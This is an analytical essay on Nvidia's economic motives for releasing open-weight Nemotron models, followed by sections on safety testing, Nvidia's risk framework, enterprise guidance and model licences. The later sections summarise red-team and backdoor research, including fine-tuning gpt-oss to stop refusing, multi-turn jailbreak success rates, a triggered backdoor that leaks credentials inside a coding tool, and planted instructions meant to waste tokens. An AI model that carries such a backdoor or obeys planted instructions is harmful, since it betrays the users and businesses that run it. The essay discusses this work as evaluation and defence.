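Free models may help hardware vendors sell chips, much as cheap printers help printer makers sell ink. In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies try to make their products' complements cheap and plentiful. One of his examples was IBM, which funded open-source software while selling consulting to the companies that used it.

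Suppose a company has $1 million a year to spend on AI. A closed model costs it $10 per million tokens. That price includes $1 for accelerators, and the rest covers other hosting costs, the developer's research and profit. With an equally good free model, the company pays only a host, which charges $2.50 per million tokens and still spends $1 of that on accelerators. A more efficient free model might need half the accelerator time and cost $2.

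| | Tokens used | Total spending | Spending on accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 100 billion | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Free model, same use | 100 billion | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Free model, whole budget spent | 400 billion | $1 million | $400,000 |
| More efficient free model, same use | 100 billion | $200,000 | $50,000 |

Spending on accelerators equals the number of tokens multiplied by the accelerator cost per token, so it rises only when use grows faster than that cost falls. The free model sells no extra chips if the customer keeps the savings, but chip sales quadruple if the customer spends the savings on more AI.

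Investors who sold Nvidia's shares after the release of Kimi K3 feared something like the last row of the table. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued the opposite about an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Liang reports in *How Nvidia is leveraging DeepSeek R1 surge to cement hardware–model domination* that Huang said R1 sped up the development of applications and increased demand for computing, chips and energy.

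Prices in late 2026 support Huang's view of demand. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's November earnings call, describes customers renewing long leases on Nvidia's Hopper chips, launched in 2022, at up to twice the original rent, while the price of using AI models kept falling. Use was evidently growing fast enough to outweigh gains in efficiency. But closed models had been getting cheaper too, so the rents don't show how much of the growth came from open weights.

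The example also leaves out what a closed developer does with its income. The developer may spend much of the other $900,000 on accelerators to train its next model. If it spends more than $300,000 on them, chip sellers earn more from the closed model than from the free one, even when the customer spends its whole budget in both cases. A hardware vendor therefore has no reason to want closed developers to fail. That may be why Nvidia backs Anthropic and OpenAI as well as open developers. Gizmodo reported that Nvidia executives told reporters they were not trying to compete with proprietary models. The company suggests using Nemotron for an agent's routine steps and other developers' proprietary models for highly specialized ones.

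### Nvidia's break-even point

Funding open models pays for itself when

mS > C

where m is the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product), S is the extra hardware sales that the models cause, and C is the cost of the models. Only sales that would not otherwise have happened count toward S. A bank that switches from Alibaba's Qwen to Nemotron on the same Nvidia chips adds nothing.

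If the models cost Nvidia $26 billion over five years, the average annual cost is $5.2 billion. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At a 75% margin, it would need about $6.9 billion in extra sales a year to cover that cost. Data center revenue in that quarter was $107.6 billion, or about $430 billion at an annual rate, so the models would pay for themselves if they raised data center sales by 1.6%, or about six days of sales a year.

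The true cost could be quite different, since the $26 billion probably comes from cloud contracts that covered more than open models. Those contracts had doubled in three months from $12.6 billion, according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. The next table shows how much the answer changes with the cost.

| Assumed cost | Cost per year | Extra sales needed per year | Share of current data center sales |
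|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion over five years | $5.2 billion | $6.9 billion | 1.6% |
| Busiest year of the cloud contracts | $6 billion | $8 billion | 1.9% |
| $26 billion plus the price of Hugging Face, over five years | $7.8 billion | $10.4 billion | 2.4% |
| Three times $26 billion, over five years | $15.6 billion | $20.8 billion | 4.8% |

The row that includes Hugging Face is somewhat harsh, since Nvidia would own a business with its own income. Nvidia expects a lower margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer, but that would raise the $6.9 billion only to about $7.3 billion.

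Extra demand does not immediately lead to extra chips, though, because Nvidia orders parts far in advance. High rental prices for old chips also suggest that buyers already want more computing power than they can get. In a shortage, a popular open model may mostly push up prices. That would also pay for the models, since higher prices increase revenue without adding manufacturing costs. An average price increase of 1.2% across Nvidia's data center products would cover $5.2 billion.

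The low threshold makes the investment look sensible but the theory hard to test. Nvidia's total revenue rose by $19.6 billion in one quarter, while the open models would have to account for only $1.7 billion of quarterly revenue to break even. Nobody outside the company could identify that contribution, and Nvidia might not be able to either. The calculation shows that Nvidia can easily afford to act on a belief that open models sell chips, whether or not it is correct.

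A vendor's market share matters more than its exact margin. Anyone can run an open-weight model on any suitable chip, so the vendor that funds the model captures only part of the new demand. If a model costs $1 billion, a vendor with 80% of the accelerator market and a 75% margin breaks even when the model raises industry-wide demand by about $1.7 billion. A vendor with 5% of the market and a 50% margin needs an increase of $40 billion. These shares are invented, but the difference helps explain why Nvidia spends so much more on open models than AMD or Intel. A small vendor does better to publish a modest model that demonstrates its own chips, as AMD did with Instella.

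A dominant chip vendor also has a reason not to fund open models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot already give away strong models that run on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could get the extra sales without paying to develop its own Nemotron models. Chip sales alone therefore don't explain why it builds them.

### Other reasons to build Nemotron

One likely reason is that Chinese developers may stop designing their models for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects no revenue from data center accelerators in China in its next quarter, so developers there have a strong reason to adapt their models to Huawei's chips. *Open-Source Speed Demon* notes that Chinese open-weight models increasingly run well on chips other than Nvidia's, so developers elsewhere who adopt these models could also switch away from Nvidia's. If this explanation is right, S is mostly sales that Nvidia would otherwise lose.

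If that were the motive, Nvidia would offer a dependable alternative to Chinese models but would not try to suppress them. That is roughly what it has done. Briski said that application developers cannot rely on a model with no planned successor, and Nvidia has since released Nemotron models regularly. It also used Chinese models to generate training examples, and Huang defended Americans' freedom to use them. A company worried mainly about China's national standing in AI would probably have been less accepting of them. Nemotron 3 Super was still weaker than its Chinese competition in some respects when it was released. It scored 36 on an index that averages ten benchmarks, compared with 42 for the similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

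Nvidia may also be protecting itself against its largest customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own accelerators and could eventually buy fewer from Nvidia. Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, described the purchase as a bet on open-source AI as competition from major customers grows. A company hedging this way would help smaller clouds, ordinary businesses and governments run AI themselves, since few of them can design a chip or train a large model.

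Nvidia's sales have shifted toward customers other than the hyperscale companies. Its revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses reached $47.5 billion in the October quarter, up 195% from a year earlier, while total data center revenue rose 110%. Those growth rates imply that sales to the hyperscale companies rose by about 71% and that the other customers' share of data center revenue grew from 31% to 44%. Open models may have contributed little to this shift, because specialized clouds such as CoreWeave rent much of their capacity to large AI developers, including those with closed models, and some of it to hyperscale companies. Open models are also an imperfect hedge against dependence on the hyperscale companies, because customers can run Nemotron on Amazon's or Google's machines.

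Building models teaches Nvidia what its future chips will need. The Decoder reported that Briski told WIRED that Nvidia trains them "to stretch our systems" and to plan its hardware, testing storage and networking as well as computation. The best evidence for this motive is that work on Nemotron led to the NVFP4 format. But the motive explains only why Nvidia trains large models, not why it releases them, since it could learn most of the same lessons from a model it kept secret. Releasing the models gives Nvidia some additional information about how outsiders use them and where they run slowly.

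If Nvidia would have trained the models anyway to improve its chips, the only added costs of publishing them are documentation, hosting, support and preparing the data for release. Nvidia would then need far less than $6.9 billion in extra sales to break even on the release.

Recruitment is a plausible motive but hard to verify. Many researchers want to publish, and closed developers increasingly prevent it. A company using open models mainly to attract staff would credit its researchers publicly and allow detailed papers, and Nvidia does both. But it could get much of that benefit from small models, without training one with 550 billion parameters. Nvidia's total operating expenses, which include most of its research salaries, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, so it could also afford to compete for researchers by paying them more.

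Nvidia also needs goodwill in Washington, where officials decide which chips it may export. If it published models to win favour, it would describe them as a service to the country and promote them to officials. At an Nvidia conference in Washington on December 1, the company began its announcement of new models by saying they would "advance U.S. technology leadership". Huang met two senators and the commerce secretary in Washington in July, and one of the senators, Mark Warner, called his argument for open weights compelling, according to The Straits Times.

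Political favour cannot explain the whole program. Nvidia published its first Nemotron models in 2023, well before open weights became a major issue in Congress, and its coalition includes a French and an Indian company. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads one of its research groups, told WIRED that Nvidia works with companies around the world and that "it's in our interest to make the ecosystem diverse and strong everywhere". Nvidia has customers worldwide, so one would expect it to have that interest.

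Research culture probably played a larger part in the early years. In 2019, when language models contributed almost nothing to chip sales, Nvidia researchers published the code and weights of StyleGAN, which generated realistic faces. The habit of publishing may outlast the original reasons for it, or it may depend on a few people, and Huang's departure partly tests which is true. According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), Nvidia announced his resignation as president and chief executive on November 12, 2026. Less than three weeks later, the company confirmed that Nemotron 4 was coming, but it had planned that model since at least March. Next year's budgets will be better evidence of whether the commitment was his or the company's.

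These motives mostly add to one another. Wanting to learn about chips explains the training, and fear of losing developers to Huawei explains the effort to make the models useful to outsiders. Political favour and recruitment are additional benefits. Nearly all of these motives serve accelerator sales, but they have different consequences for safety. Delaying a risky release would do little harm to a company that mostly wants to learn about its chips, but much more to one afraid of losing developers.

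### Models fitted to the hardware

If Nvidia publishes models to sell chips, it should design them to run especially well on its own chips. The clearest example is the number format. NVFP4 stores each value in four bits, which allows only 16 different codes. To represent both large and small numbers, it divides the values into blocks of 16 and gives each block an eight-bit scaling factor, with a further factor for the whole array. This takes about 4.5 bits per value, so the weights of Nemotron 3 Super would need about 68 gigabytes if Nvidia stored all of them this way, compared with about 240 at 16 bits.

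Accelerators in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, can do arithmetic directly on numbers in NVFP4, a four-bit format. Developers usually train a model in a more precise format and compress it later, which can make it less accurate. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super largely in NVFP4 from the start, so the model learned to work with the less precise numbers. Nvidia's 2025 paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares the format with eight-bit training, using a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The NVFP4 version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the eight-bit version scored 62.62%.

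AMD's MI350 accelerators also support four-bit arithmetic, but in a different format, MXFP4, which AMD, Intel, Nvidia and other companies agreed on as a shared standard. It uses blocks of 32 values and coarser scaling factors. OpenAI, which does not sell chips, chose MXFP4 for gpt-oss-120b. Someone with AMD's chips who downloads the NVFP4 version of Nemotron has to convert it, which may reduce its accuracy, or expand it into a larger format, which takes more memory and loses much of the speed.

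But Nvidia also publishes 16-bit weights, which AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs can handle. Open-source programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp support several makers' chips, so the owner of an AMD system should be able to run Nemotron without Nvidia's help. How well it would run is less clear, because the speed tests in Nvidia's technical report use only its own B200 accelerators. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports about 442 tokens per second for Nemotron 3 Super, compared with 278 for gpt-oss-120b, but those figures don't show how either model runs on a rival's hardware. A fair test would run both models on Nvidia and AMD systems of similar price, using the best format for each. If Nemotron's lead shrank sharply on AMD's chips, that would be good evidence that Nvidia designed it specifically for its own hardware.

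Nvidia's design favors its own chips without shutting out other companies' chips. Huang promised similar openness at Hugging Face. A company trying to lock customers in would have published only the NVFP4 weights. Avoiding lock-in may make commercial sense, since developers who distrust Nvidia could easily choose another free model.

Nvidia also works to reduce the computing that each task requires. It advertised Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model that makes quick choices for AI agents, partly for lowering computing use. Nvidia sells computing, so it may expect cheaper tasks to lead customers to run many more of them. Lower computing use is also a way to win users from slower models.

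Huawei has tied a model's structure to its hardware more closely. Its 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE, published in mid-2025, is a mixture-of-experts model like Nemotron. In most such models, a few experts get more work than the others, so some chips sit idle while the busy ones finish. Huawei divided the experts into equal groups, put each group on a different Ascend chip and made the model choose the same number from every group, which keeps the chips about equally busy. The technique could work on other hardware, but Huawei designed and tuned it for Ascend.

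### Clouds with closed models to protect

Google, Amazon and Microsoft face a different calculation because they sell access to models as well as computing. For them, publishing a model pays only when

mS > C + L

where S is now mainly extra cloud rentals and L is the profit they lose when customers stop paying for the closed version. Nvidia earns little from selling access to models, so its L is close to zero.

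A hypothetical cloud provider makes $4 billion a year from a closed model and would lose half of that by publishing the weights. Preparing the release would cost another $200 million. With a 40% margin on rentals, the company would need $5.5 billion in extra rentals to break even. Customers could also take the weights to a competitor, so if the company has a quarter of the cloud market, total rentals would have to grow by $22 billion, and it therefore keeps the model closed.

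This explains why Google gives away the small Gemma models but not Gemini. Gemma takes few sales from Gemini, and it attracts developers, some of whom may later pay for Gemini or rent Google's TPUs. The same reasoning explains Microsoft's small Phi models. As Shepard points out, closed developers also have to earn back the high cost of training, which a chip seller can recover through hardware sales.

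Hosting someone else's open model is much more attractive to a cloud provider than publishing its own. Amazon did not pay to train Nemotron 3 Nano or DeepSeek's models, so C is small, and customers who want them may rent from another cloud if Amazon doesn't offer them. Open models also give a cloud provider some bargaining power with closed developers, because customers have something to switch to. A cloud provider that might lose by publishing its own best model can therefore still gain when a competitor publishes one, so Microsoft and Google may have signed the July letter sincerely.

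Owning part of a closed developer gives cloud companies a share of its growth and often a very large customer. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, and Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Anthropic also trains on Amazon's Trainium chips and gives feedback that helps Amazon improve them. Google and Amazon can therefore learn what their next chips need from a demanding user, which is one of the benefits Nvidia gets from Nemotron, without giving away any weights.

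IBM earns little from selling access to models, so it gives up little income by publishing its main Granite models. It profits from what it sells alongside them, much as it did in Spolsky's example a quarter of a century earlier.

### Why Alibaba and Huawei publish more

Alibaba runs a cloud and could keep its large models private, as Google does, but it has published much larger models than Google has. This is probably partly because many American and European companies would hesitate to send private data to a Chinese cloud, so Alibaba would lose few foreign subscriptions by publishing weights. Free models also bring it users and a reputation that would have been hard to buy.

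Cloud sales only partly explain Alibaba's release of Qwen. Alibaba has a good chance of renting out the machines when a customer in China adopts the model, but it earns nothing directly when an American startup runs it on an American cloud. Alibaba may hope to benefit later from foreign developers' improvements to Qwen and their familiarity with it, but that return is much less certain than the return to Nvidia, whose chips run Qwen in many American cloud data centers.

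Alibaba has become more protective of models that it can sell. It keeps its Max language models closed, and although it published the weights of its Wan 2.1 and 2.2 video models, it offered Wan 2.5, released in September 2025, only as a service. The formula predicts that a company will withhold a model's weights when the model becomes good enough for people to pay for.

Huawei's position is more like Nvidia's. It earns little from selling access to models abroad, and it wants developers to learn the software for its Ascend chips. When it published Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei described the release as part of its strategy to build an ecosystem around Ascend. It later promised to open up CANN, the software for programming those chips. Nvidia's absence from the Chinese market also lets Huawei capture more of the demand its models create, because if a release persuades Chinese companies to buy domestic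 accelerators, they will have to buy many of them from Huawei.

### Models that companies held back

If a hardware vendor cared only about chip sales, it would publish every useful model as soon as it was ready. Nvidia's language models nearly fit this pattern. In December 2025 the company promised Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra for the first half of 2026, and it released both on time. All its main Nemotron language models have come with downloadable weights.

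Nvidia has held back at least one other model. In November 2024 it presented Fugatto, which creates and alters music, voices and other sounds from written instructions. Catanzaro said Nvidia had no immediate plans to release it because people might use it to make harmful material. So the company can decide that a risk outweighs the benefits of openness. It gave up little revenue, though, because a sound generator of 2.5 billion parameters would have led to few accelerator sales. Withholding a popular Nemotron model would cost Nvidia more revenue and be much stronger evidence of its priorities.

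Cloud companies have withdrawn models after publishing them, even when doing so accomplished little. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers took down WizardLM-2 shortly after its release, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output, but other people had already copied the weights. In November 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an accusation against her. Developers could still download the weights. Embarrassment and political pressure can evidently outweigh the gain from a release.

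Nvidia has not yet faced the hardest case, a language model of its own that matches the best closed ones. It could earn billions by charging for such a model, so L would no longer be close to zero. Selling it would also put Nvidia in direct competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which buy its chips or rent them from companies that do. Publishing it would hurt them too, by giving away what they sell. If Nvidia still published the weights, the most likely reason would be fear of losing chip sales to Huawei or to its customers' own accelerators. Keeping the model closed after a dangerous test result would suggest caution, but doing so once customers offered to pay would look more like Alibaba's decision about Wan 2.5.

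## What safety testing, documents and licence terms come with these models

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are still the clearest public example of a developer checking what a hostile user could do with an open-weight model. Nvidia has concentrated on helping businesses run its models safely. It has its own safety framework and, with Microsoft, has published guidance and tests for business users. Its licence used to end the rights of users who removed guardrails without replacing them, but Nvidia has since adopted a more permissive one.

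### Tests before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then gave it a web browser and rewarded it for solving problems related to making biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in which a model breaks into a test system to find hidden text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the work.

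The altered gpt-oss models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was also below "High" and published the weights.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method and adopted some of their suggestions, but it made the decision to release gpt-oss itself. Transformer objects that OpenAI decided under internal rules and measured gpt-oss partly against whatever other models were available, a standard that changes as new models come out. Alibaba and DeepSeek released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

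The table compares what developers have reported about some of their larger open-weight models. A dash means there is no confirmed public result, though the developer may have run the test.

| Model | Biological and cyber misuse | Tests after hostile fine-tuning | Outside role before release | Stated bar to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | — | — | — | Committee approval for the highest risk class |
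| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Both | Yes, in both fields | Experts reviewed the method | "High" danger level |
| Google Gemma 3 (2025) | Knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks | — | — | — |
| Alibaba Qwen3 (2025) | — | — | — | — |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 (2025) | Refusal of requests in both fields | — | — | — |

These tests measure different things. Google used multiple-choice questions to test Gemma 3's knowledge of the relevant weapons and found little. Moonshot sent Kimi K2 harmful requests, some in disguise, and recorded how often it refused them. A refusal test shows how a model behaves as released, which is useful to an ordinary customer. But fine-tuning can remove the refusals, so the model's capabilities matter more for an open release. Tests of one version are also a poor guide to the next, and Kimi K3 is far more capable than K2.

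NVIDIA (2026) published a long table of results on the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but none of them measures help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The model solved 71.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and 56.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. An agent with those skills may also be able to find and exploit flaws in software. Nvidia included safety among the subjects of the model's reinforcement learning, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

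Nvidia described three kinds of safety test for an earlier family, the Llama Nemotron models of 2025. It ran garak, its own program for probing language models with known attacks, tested the models' answers to a dataset of unsafe requests, and had people try to draw out harmful content. These are sensible checks on the models as published, but they don't show what someone could train them to do afterward.

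Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Cisco tested eight models from different companies, including Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and found all of them highly susceptible to attacks spread over several messages. The success rate ranged from about 26% for a small Gemma model to about 93% for Mistral Large 2. Such tests can guide customers and future releases, but they come too late to stop the release of the tested model.

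### Nvidia's safety framework

Nvidia's framework took effect in August 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) rates each model from MR1 to MR5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three ratings becomes the model's risk class, which determines who must approve it.

| Class | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Object detection, use in shops | Engineers document test results |
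| MR2 | Text generation, use in banking or education | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Molecule discovery, use in healthcare or robotics | Engineers document results and safety measures, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Biometric identification, use in defense, agents under human oversight | Detailed assessment, approval by the head of the business unit |
| MR5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities, agents that act without approval | Detailed assessment, approval by an independent committee |

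Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example of an independent committee, so "independent" here can mean separate from the team that built the model but inside the company.

Where Nvidia draws the line between MR4 and MR5 matters a great deal for Nemotron, because the head of a business unit can approve an MR4 model and presumably also answers for the unit's commercial results. Nvidia promotes Nemotron 3 Ultra for complex agents, which could put it in either class depending on whether a person approves the agents' actions. Whoever downloads the weights decides whether to require that approval, after Nvidia has assigned the class.

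Simkin and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models, which they defined as models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. This unusually narrow definition excludes a model that only matches the best closed models, even though anyone could use its abilities unmonitored. The framework could still place such a model in MR5 because of its undefined capabilities, so the definition may have little effect in practice.

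For models that need a detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other factors each score 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, arrive faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The total can range from 1 to 64.

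Suppose a model might help someone start an epidemic. The event is very unlikely (1), permanent and sudden (2 + 2), and hard to detect and predict (2 + 2), so it scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A fault that often produces brief, gradual errors, equally hard to detect and predict, would also score 16 (4 × 1 × 4). The scores are equal because the formula has no term for the number of people harmed. A localized hazard scores lower for predictability, but even the worst predictability score only doubles or quadruples one small part of the total. The method seems to come from product engineering, where the harm from a single fault is usually limited.

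In the framework's worked example, blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast a user can make requests and hiding a watermark in the output cut a model's disinformation risk from 49 to 5. The example is probably only an illustration, since no combination of the permitted scores gives 49. All three measures depend on someone controlling the system that runs the model. A propagandist with a copy of the weights could skip the first two and might be able to avoid the watermark as well, leaving the risk close to where it started.

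Many of the framework's other measures have the same problem, including identity checks on heavy users, returning to an earlier version and withdrawing the model from the market. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download. They also allow Nvidia to lower a model's class by technically restricting where it can operate, but such restrictions would be hard to enforce on someone else's computer.

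Some commitments do apply before release, when they are most useful for an open-weight model. The framework names four dangers to look for:

- finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- discrimination on a large scale

Nvidia promises to let only essential staff access the weights of a model that shows frontier abilities in testing. It plans to test models with public benchmarks, human testers and garak. One of the benchmarks, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. But the framework's section on evaluation sets no score, on WMDP or any other test, that would stop a release. Engineers and managers therefore have to decide case by case whether to release a model, possibly close to its launch date.

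In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Nvidia, against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI found that companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify which model abilities would make them pause development. Nvidia's framework cites earlier work by SaferAI on how to rate developers, so its writers knew what the raters would look for.

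### Guidance for companies that run the models

Microsoft and Nvidia have written *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a guide for organizations that download a model and run it themselves. Scovetta (2026) announced the guide on October 16, 2026, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the two companies sort the risks into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

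Microsoft and Nvidia argue that a system's risk depends on its use and safeguards as well as on whether its weights are open. A bank's customer-service assistant can leak account details whether its model is open or closed. But the provider of a closed model often filters requests and watches for abuse, while an open-weight model may come as files without these protections. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's advice to companies, lists some of the work that then passes to the customer, including controlling access, monitoring, filtering content, fixing vulnerabilities and complying with privacy law.

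The guide advises companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A matching cryptographic signature shows that the customer has the same weights the signer published. If there is no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia want the customer to record the model's integrity as an unresolved risk. Someone may have fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model before the customer received it, which can weaken its safeguards without noticeably reducing its performance.

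Behavioural tests can easily miss deliberate tampering. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a small open model. The model behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, then leaked the project's credentials while running inside OpenAI's Codex programming tool. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by making small changes to a model's built-in memory. A signature would help a customer check that a model is the original from a developer it trusts. It would not reveal a backdoor that the developer had planted, because the signature would match the corrupted weights.

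Nvidia also sells this kind of assurance. It signs the models in its NIM packages and audits their code and weights, so that customers can detect unauthorized changes. NIM comes with a licence for the paid NVIDIA AI Enterprise suite. Nvidia says its earlier "AI safety recipe", a set of datasets, tests and training methods, is for people such as chief information officers, who have to apply a company's policies to an open model.

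On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that turns the October guidance into measurements. In the recommended procedure, a company compares candidate models, tests the chosen one for weaknesses, trains it further to reduce them and tests it again. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *助力AI管控*, describes several contributions from partners. Cisco supplied models and tools for checking code, monitoring an agent's use of other software, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is working with Nvidia on a monitor that looks for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity. This could let a company intervene more precisely than by having the model refuse.

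These tools mostly protect the business that runs the model, along with its staff, its customers and others it deals with. A company that tests for bias may treat job applicants more fairly, and one that prevents its agents from being hijacked may stop them from attacking others. Some of the tests also cover requests for help with weapons or violence, which could harm members of the public.

But the company running the model decides whether to use any of this. A criminal who wants help with malware has no reason to run Cisco's checks or Goodfire's monitor. The guidance can make responsible users safer, but it doesn't reduce what irresponsible users can do, so it addresses only part of the critics' concern about chip sellers. Nvidia would address more of that concern if it set a failing score on Model Risk Bench in advance and withheld any of its own models that failed.

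### Scale AI's training experiment

On the same day, Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests for AI developers, reported that further training had made Nemotron models safer. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) covers four risks from the October guidance. Scale AI paired requests a model should refuse with similar ones it should answer, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

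For example, an analyst on an isolated government network might ask for a summary of public reports on a chemical plant accident, then ask how to cause such an accident, supposedly for a training exercise. No outside filter screens these requests, so the model itself has to tell them apart.

Scale measured this with its own benchmark, FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, on examples of dangerous, borderline and harmless requests, then used direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. For some other risks, it used a different model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt.

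| Measure | Model | Before | After | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking on (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 | The public |
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking off (lower is better) | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 | The public |
| Requests for improper profiling declined | Bolt | 8% | 59% | People whom the business assesses |
| Planted instructions to waste tokens ignored | Bolt | 47% | 93% | The business |

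With "thinking" on, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This setting affected the risk score more than the training did. After training, Lightning with thinking off still scored much worse than the original model with thinking on. A company might turn thinking off to get faster and cheaper answers without realizing how much riskier that makes the model.

Thinking had a similar effect on another test, which measured how often Lightning pointed out that a question lacked a necessary fact. Lightning did so 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with it off. Scale described the difference as a gap for future training to close.

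The training that improved Lightning's results on FORTRESS also raised the share of harmless requests it refused with thinking on, from 8.0% to 12.5%, or about 22 more refusals out of 500. The first stage of training achieved nearly half of the safety gain, cutting the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8, without adding refusals. A company that mainly needs help with legitimate security work might reasonably stop after that stage. Lightning's score on a graduate-level science test did not fall.

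The profiling test used 260 requests that asked the model to sort people by traits such as their presumed religion or national origin. Each was paired with a lawful version of the same task that involved no profiling. After training, Bolt still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. It declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas absent from its training data, so it seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden questions. Overall, it still complied with about two in five profiling requests.

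That training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. The low cost helps businesses that want to add safeguards, but it also suggests that someone could cheaply train a model to be less safe. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes safeguards on open-weight models as quick and cheap to remove. Scale's headline results all measure responses to prompts, so they don't show whether the gains would last after further fine-tuning. Scale could test this by giving a separate team the hardened model and perhaps a few hundred dollars to try to restore the old behaviour.

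Scale has a commercial interest in the outcome. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) presents the results as an example of Scale Post-Training, a service it sells to businesses and government agencies, and invites readers to get in touch about their own models. Scale also wrote FORTRESS, and its staff testers wrote part of the training data. Even if no test question leaked into the training data, the test and the data may reflect the same assumptions about what a dangerous request looks like. An outside group using its own prompts could check how far the improvement extends.

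Scale also found that, before this training, Lightning and the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave fewer harmful responses on FORTRESS than comparable open models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Nvidia neglects safety because it sells chips. However, the result concerns the models' willingness to answer, which a determined attacker can change.

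### What the licences forbid

Nvidia used to release many of its models under the NVIDIA Open Model License, which automatically ended a user's rights if they disabled or weakened a guardrail without replacing it with a substantially similar one suited to the intended use. A hospital could replace Nvidia's filter with one that allowed frank medical questions, but someone who removed the refusals without a substitute would lose the right to use the model.

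Nvidia had dropped the guardrail condition for its largest model by June 4, 2026, when it released Nemotron 3 Ultra under a different licence, OpenMDW-1.1. It also uses OpenMDW-1.1 for Nemotron 3.5. The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 as a single permissive licence for a model's weights, code and data. It lets people use, change and share all of these for any purpose, and it doesn't restrict the model's output. Anyone who passes the materials on has to include the licence and the original notices, and a user who sues over patents or copyright in them loses the rights the licence grants.

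| Model | Licence | Main restriction on use |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Nemotron models | NVIDIA Open Model License | Rights end if the user removes guardrails without a suitable replacement |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.5 | OpenMDW-1.1 | None on purpose |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | Users must obey the law |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma Terms of Use | A list of prohibited uses, including getting around safety filters |
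| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None on purpose |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None on purpose |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT licence | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |

Google made a similar change. It had reserved the right to restrict the use of Gemma 3 if someone broke its rules, but it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of prohibited uses. The two changes brought the American licences closer to the permissive licences of Chinese rivals.

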